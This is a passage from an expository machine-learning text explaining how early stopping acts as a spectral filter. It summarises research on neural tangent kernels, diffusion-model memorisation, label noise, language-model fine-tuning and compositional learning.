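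An experiment on handwritten digits had a similar result. Each network trained on two common digits, with 100 examples each, and two rare ones, with ten each. With the ordinary loss, the network separated the two common digits from each other by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the rare ones from each other at step 183. With the weighted loss, it improved on all four classes at once and had largely separated them by step 70.

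That experiment tests the formula only indirectly. It used cross-entropy and a different optimiser, and it weighted examples by the inverse class frequency instead of its square root. In the linear model, those stronger weights would make the rare classes separate before the common ones.

The optimiser Muon can reverse the order even without weights, because it makes all the singular values of each update equal. In Sabanayagam and Lucey's two-matrix model, the components of each matrix then grow at the same constant speed until they reach their targets. If each matrix starts at 0.01, a direction with a target of 1 for the product finishes at t = 0.99, and one with a target of 4 finishes at t = 1.99. Stopping between these times leaves the leading direction unfinished and the trailing one complete. Muon also drives a component whose target is zero to exactly zero in finite time, whereas gradient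 descent leaves a slowly shrinking remainder.

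## How far the account carries over to neural networks

The filter formulas require a kernel that stays fixed during training. A neural network also has a kernel, but it depends on the weights, which change during training. In a very wide network the kernel can stay almost constant, and the formulas then apply. In most practical networks it changes, so the evidence for a spectral filter comes from experiments. Some measured the kernel's eigenvalues, while others only inferred a filter from the order in which a network learned things.

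### The neural tangent kernel

Let f(x) be a network's output and ∇f(x) its gradient, which lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. A small change in the weights changes f(x) by the inner product of that change with ∇f(x). Gradient flow on the squared error moves the weights along the gradients at the training inputs, each multiplied by its residual. Together these two facts give

df(x)/dt = (1/n) · Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

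This is the equation for kernel gradient flow. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced K in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if their outputs respond in the same way to changes in the weights. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) notes that the kernel matrix governs training exactly at any width, as long as one recalculates it as the weights change.

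In a very wide network with suitably scaled starting weights, K stays nearly constant during training. This is because so many weights contribute to the output that each needs to move only slightly to fit the labels, which leaves the gradients nearly unchanged. In this "lazy regime", with squared error and an output that starts at zero, each eigendirection has the usual filter factor, 1 − exp(−λt).

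### When the features move

A very small network shows what happens outside the lazy regime. Let f(x) = a(w·x), where a is a single number and w is a vector with two entries. Its tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = a²(x·x′) + (w·x)(w·x′).

Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their labels are 0.6 and 0.8, and w starts at zero. The kernel matrix K is initially a² times the identity, so both eigenvalues are a². During training, w grows in the direction of the labels, and the second term of the kernel raises the eigenvalue in that direction. The table gives the eigenvalues of K before and after training.

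| Starting value of a | Both eigenvalues at the start | Along the labels at the end | Perpendicular to the labels at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100.02 | 100.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 1.01 |

When a = 10, the kernel barely changes and the fixed-kernel formula is very accurate. When a = 0.1, one eigenvalue grows 200-fold and the other 100-fold. The direction (0.6, 0.8) then becomes the leading eigendirection only because the labels point that way. The S-curves of the word-embedding model have a similar cause.

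With a fixed kernel, the filter factors don't depend on the labels, but they do once the features change during training. A network can therefore learn quickly along a direction that would have been slow under its initial kernel, which helps if the direction contains signal and hurts if it contains noise. If the eigenvectors rotate during training, the components also mix, and no single filter factor describes any of them.

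### Low frequencies first

One can look for a filter without calculating a kernel by recording the order in which a network learns different patterns. Rahaman and colleagues (2019) and Zhi-Qin John Xu and colleagues (2020) reported that deep networks learn low-frequency functions, which vary slowly with the input, before high-frequency ones. The first group called this spectral bias and the second the frequency principle.

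A fixed kernel also learns slower waves first when its eigendirections are waves, as on a ring, because common kernels give slower waves larger eigenvalues. On photographs, a kernel's eigendirections are not simple waves, so frequency is only a rough substitute for the eigenvalue. Experiments on frequency therefore establish an order of learning, and one can infer a filter from that order.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, start from this order and suggest that it probably explains why image generators first learn a smooth function that hardly depends on the particular training images. Their experiments tested the timing of learning, not its frequency content.

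### Diffusion models and copied images

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to real images and have a network predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The best prediction depends on which clean images are possible. If all faces are possible, the model generates new ones, but if only the n training images are possible, it reproduces those. An exact minimiser of the training loss reproduces the training images, so a flexible enough network trained for long enough ends up copying them.

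Bonnaire and colleagues measured when copying begins. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, which they reduced to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels. Their training sets ranged from 128 to 32,768 images. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions, with 4 million weights in the main experiments.

They generated 10,000 images at each of 40 points in each run. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; a lower FID means better images. They counted a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

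Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the training set size n, while memorisation began at around 300n steps. The next table applies these two rules.

| Training images n | Good images from about | Memorisation from about |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 steps | 38,000 steps |
| 1,024 | 100,000 steps | 310,000 steps |
| 8,192 | 100,000 steps | 2.5 million steps |
| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | 9.8 million steps |

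The time a network needs to produce good images and the time at which it begins copying its training images are equal at about 330 training images. With fewer images, no stopping time gives output that is both good and new. A network trained on 1,024 images had copied nothing after 190,000 steps, but 47.2 per cent of its output was memorised after 1.62 million steps. Doubling the number of channels in the network roughly halved both times.

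Larger training sets delay memorisation even when the model sees each example equally often. In the larger runs, which used 512 images per step, each image had appeared about 154,000 times after 300n steps, whatever the value of n, so repetition could have explained the factor of n. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using every training image in every step, for training sets of 128 to 512 images. Each image then appeared once per step, but the memorisation time still grew in proportion to n. A small network trained in the same way on artificial data, with up to 4,096 examples, gave the same result.

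Bonnaire and colleagues inferred the filter from the two times and from a simpler model that reproduces them. They did not measure the U-Net's eigenvalues in these experiments.

### Two groups of eigenvalues

The simpler model is a random-features network with p hidden units and random input weights. Training changes only the output weights, so the kernel is fixed. The data are n points drawn from a normal distribution in d dimensions.

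When p is much larger than n and n is much larger than d, the eigenvalues fall into the following groups, up to constants.

| Number of directions | Eigenvalue | Learning time | Effect of fitting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | p/d | 1 | The model learns the true distribution |
| n | p/n | n/d | The model fits irregularities around single training points |
| p − n − d | Constant | Not relevant | None on training or test loss |

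With 3,200 examples in 100 dimensions, the second group takes roughly 32 times as long as the first. Stopping training between these two times gives a model that has learned the distribution but not the individual points.

The factor of n arises because a pattern shared by all the examples contributes to every term of the average loss, while a pattern confined to one example contributes to only one of the n terms. The second pattern's eigenvalue therefore shrinks as 1/n.

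### Measuring the eigenvalues of an image network

Urfin and colleagues looked for the two groups in the tangent kernel itself. A diffusion model is trained on many noisy versions of each image, so they built the kernel matrix from m noisy copies of every training image. In their theory for very wide networks, the large eigenvalues belong to patterns of the whole data set, and the small ones to patterns that distinguish noisy copies of the same image. The group of small eigenvalues doesn't exist when m = 1.

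Fitting the second group causes an error that more data cannot remove. In the theory, the squared bias at convergence does not shrink as n grows. With the best ridge penalty, a substitute for the best stopping time, the squared bias falls as 1/n².

One experiment used the exact tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network on small grey CelebA images. It applied a spectral cut-off, keeping only the r leading eigendirections, and generated faces from the result. The training sets had n = 256 to 3,072 images, with 8 noisy copies of each. Recognisable faces appeared at roughly the same r for every n, while the r at which the model began to copy training images grew in proportion to n. For the larger training sets, the test error was lowest near r = n. With 3,072 images and all 24,576 eigendirections, every generated face in the examples reproduced a training image.

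This measures the filter directly, though for a fixed kernel. The first group contained about n eigenvalues instead of the d that the theory predicted, probably because images vary far more in some directions than in others.

In a second experiment, Urfin and colleagues let the features change by training an ordinary U-Net on 256 images, and they recalculated its kernel matrix during the run. Individual eigenvalues rose and fell, but the gap stayed near the 256th eigenvalue while the memorised share of the output grew from 0 to 86 per cent.

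A repeat of the run added a penalty equal to the 256th eigenvalue, updated as training changed it. This penalty mainly suppresses the smaller eigenvalues. Over 10,000 steps the network copied nothing, and its test loss was no worse than without the penalty, when about half of its output was copied. This is stronger evidence than timing alone because it comes from changing the filter and observing the effect. However, the eigenvalues don't show whether the eigendirections stayed the same, and there is still no proof for networks whose features change during training.

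### The 2026 reassessment of memorisation

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, repeated the timing experiments on CIFAR-10 with 2,048 to 16,384 training images and U-Nets of 3 to 201 million weights. The memorisation time again grew in proportion to the number of images. They conclude that early stopping largely explains why diffusion models trained on large data sets don't memorise, since reaching the memorisation time would take too much compute. At 300 steps per image, for example, the memorisation time for a million images would be 300 million steps.

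They are much less sure what a network learns before that time. The distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again, although they had expected image quality to improve steadily until copying began. This happened whether they compared the output with training images or with new ones, so ordinary overfitting can't explain it. They note a similar rise in the earlier CelebA results but saw none in experiments on ImageNet, a larger image collection.

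Marion and Wu tested whether the network learns to remove different levels of noise at different speeds, but found no meaningful pattern. That test doesn't rule out the network learning some eigendirections faster than others at a single noise level. So far, the two groups of eigenvalues account for when copying starts but not for when the images are best.

A single memorisation time is also a simplification. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which large generators, including Stable Diffusion, reproduced some of their training images. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) recorded the first step at which each training example appeared in a model's output. The data followed artificial rules that made some examples more typical than others. The model copied typical examples sooner, though each example appeared only once in the training set. It also reproduced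 fragments of examples before copying any example completely.

### Wrong labels

In classification, early stopping can let a network predict the true labels of training points that were mislabeled. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved this in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* for inputs that form tight clusters, where all the points in a cluster have the same true label but some are mislabeled.

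Suppose a cluster contains ten points whose true label is 1, but two of them are mislabelled −1. The average label is then 0.6. The pattern that is constant over the cluster has a large eigenvalue, so the network soon predicts about 0.6 for all ten points. To fit the two wrong labels, it must also learn patterns that separate nearly identical points, which have small eigenvalues and take much longer to learn. The wrong labels do affect the early prediction, which is about 0.6 instead of 1, but they don't change the predicted class, since 0.6 is closer to 1 than to −1.

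The theorem covers a wide network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error from random starting weights. With K clusters, gradient descent needs at most on the order of K steps to assign every training point its true class, even where the given label is wrong. For two classes labelled −1 and 1, up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. The clusters must be very tight, and the width must grow as a power of K but need not grow with the number of examples.

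Li and colleagues also proved that fitting a wrong label requires the weights to move far from their starting values. If two points lie a distance ε apart and their labels differ by δ, the weights must move by at least a constant times δ/ε, up to a small correction. The network therefore can't fit wrong labels inside a tight cluster if the weights stay close to their starting values.

In one experiment, a four-layer network was trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, with up to half of the labels replaced at random. After a few passes through the data, its predictions matched the true labels on nearly all the training images. After 200 passes, it had fitted the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new digits had fallen.

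In a deeper network, measured on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, only 10 to 20 singular values of the gradient matrix were larger than a tenth of the largest. The tangent kernel's eigenvalues are the squares of these values, so all the other directions learn at most a hundredth as fast as the leading one. The distribution of singular values looked similar before and after training. The claim that wrong labels on real images lie mainly along the slow directions is an inference from the cluster model, because the experiment measured only the kernel's eigenvalues.

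### Two-layer networks with moving features

Two analyses from 2025 follow networks that leave the lazy regime. Both find that late training harms prediction, though neither uses fixed eigendirections.

Han and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, gave each input two parts: a signal that depends on its true class, and random noise specific to that example. They flipped some training labels and tracked how strongly a two-layer convolutional network responded to the signal and to each example's noise. At the end of the first stage of training, the response to the signal is larger than the response to the noise, and the network assigns every training example to its true class. Later, the noise response becomes the larger one for a fixed share of the flipped examples, and the network fits their wrong labels.

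If a fifth of the labels in each class are flipped, the theorem gives a final test error of at least 10 per cent. This bound depends on an unusual test set, in which each new input contains noise from a training example plus fresh noise. Memorised noise therefore directly affects predictions on new inputs, which need not happen with other data.

*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) studies two-layer networks trained on labels that depend on one hidden direction of the input, plus noise. When the starting weights are small, training passes through three stages.

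| Training time | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Of order 1 | Falls as the network finds the hidden direction | Falls equally |
| Between 1 and m | Falls slowly | Stays about the same |
| Of order m or longer | Falls to zero | Rises |

In the last stage the network loses what it learned about the hidden direction, and its test error rises to that of a kernel method whose kernel doesn't depend on the data. A fixed-kernel filter cannot lose such a direction because it never learns one. Overfitting starts later in wider networks, but the comparison increases the number of examples in proportion to the width. Montanari and Urbani derived the three stages with methods from statistical physics that replace the network with a simpler random model. They proved two results that support this description and found that it described real two-layer networks well.

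Neither analysis explains the cats-and-dogs experiment, in which large, deep networks hardly got worse after memorising random labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how such networks learn features that make this possible.

### Fine-tuning a language model

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a new task, often takes only two to five passes through the new data. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, explain this with a kernel argument. They prove that the tangent kernel stays nearly constant during fine-tuning if the transformer is wide enough. The filter then acts on the difference between the new labels and the pretrained model's predictions.

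If θ now stands for the distance the coefficient still has to move, the earlier formula for the best stopping time along one direction shows why a good start shortens training. With λ = 0.1, 100 examples and σ² = 1, reducing that distance from 1 to 0.1 cuts the best time from 24 to about 1. Small changes in the kernel also accumulate as training continues, which Sun and Raskutti give as a second reason to stop early.

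Their theory also predicts that tasks with faster eigenvalue decay need fewer examples. If the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−α), the error should fall as n^(−α/(α + 1)), where n is the number of examples. To test this, they calculated the kernel matrix of GPT-Neo, an open language model with 1.3 billion weights, on 100 examples from each of six tasks. The last column applies the formula.

| Task | Measured decay α | Predicted fall in error with ten times the data |
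|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (sentiment) | 1.24 | 3.6-fold |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.10 | 3.3-fold |
| RTE (logical entailment) | 1.02 | 3.2-fold |
| SemRel (related sentences) | 1.20 | 3.5-fold |
| STS-12 (similar sentences) | 1.16 | 3.4-fold |
| STS-B (similar sentences) | 1.08 | 3.3-fold |

The first three tasks are classification and the last three are regression. Within each group, the model did best where the eigenvalues fell fastest. On Amazon reviews, it came close to its best accuracy with fewer than 500 examples.

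This is weak support for the theory. The predicted rates are almost the same for all six tasks, so differences in difficulty or label noise could easily produce the observed order. Three tasks would also match a predicted order by chance one time in six, and the estimates for SemRel and STS-12 overlap. The experiment measured the eigenvalues before fine-tuning and chose the stopping time with held-out data. It did not track how fast the model learned each eigendirection, so the evidence for a spectral filter is indirect.

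### Predicted learning times in compositional tasks

A stricter test is to predict when a network will learn something and then check the prediction. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) does this for artificial worlds of entities and relations. The model gives each entity a position and each relation a displacement, both with 16 coordinates. To learn that relation r leads from entity a to entity b, it adjusts these coordinates until a's position plus r's displacement equals b's position.

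In worlds where a relation z always has the same effect as x followed by y, the model must learn this rule from separate facts about x, y and z. It is then tested on facts about z that were left out of training. The filter here removes the initial error, which comes from the random initialization. The training facts determine a matrix whose eigenvalues give the speed at which each component of that error decays. The error in a rule is a weighted sum of these components, so a rule that depends mostly on fast-decaying components becomes usable sooner.

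Rydel trained networks with one, two and three layers in 200 worlds each, with 16 rules per world. In the one-layer networks, the median learning time ranged from 4,000 passes through the data for the fastest rule to 21,438 for the slowest. Rydel measured the networks every 25 passes, and the predicted learning time was within 25 passes of the observed one for 100.0 per cent of the rules with one layer, 99.9 per cent with two and 98.8 per cent with three. The predictions used no parameters fitted to the results.

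With one layer, the experiment measures the filter directly. With more layers, the components interact, so the predictions came from numerically solving the network's average training equations, starting from its actual initial weights. This tests whether the equations describe training, but not whether each eigendirection has its own filter factor. All the networks were linear, and it is unknown whether the predictions would hold for nonlinear ones.

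Some rules depend on a direction with eigenvalue zero, which the training facts leave undetermined. In one experiment, the networks learned two groups of entities separately, and no training fact fixed the position of one group relative to the other. The one-layer networks answered an average of 1.0 of 80 questions that compared entities across the groups. Adding a single fact that connected the groups raised the average to 77.8 after another 30,000 passes, while networks that continued training without that fact answered 0.7.

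Across the three depths, the new fact also caused 468 of the 600 networks that received it to lose at least one fact they had already learned. All but one of those networks recovered.
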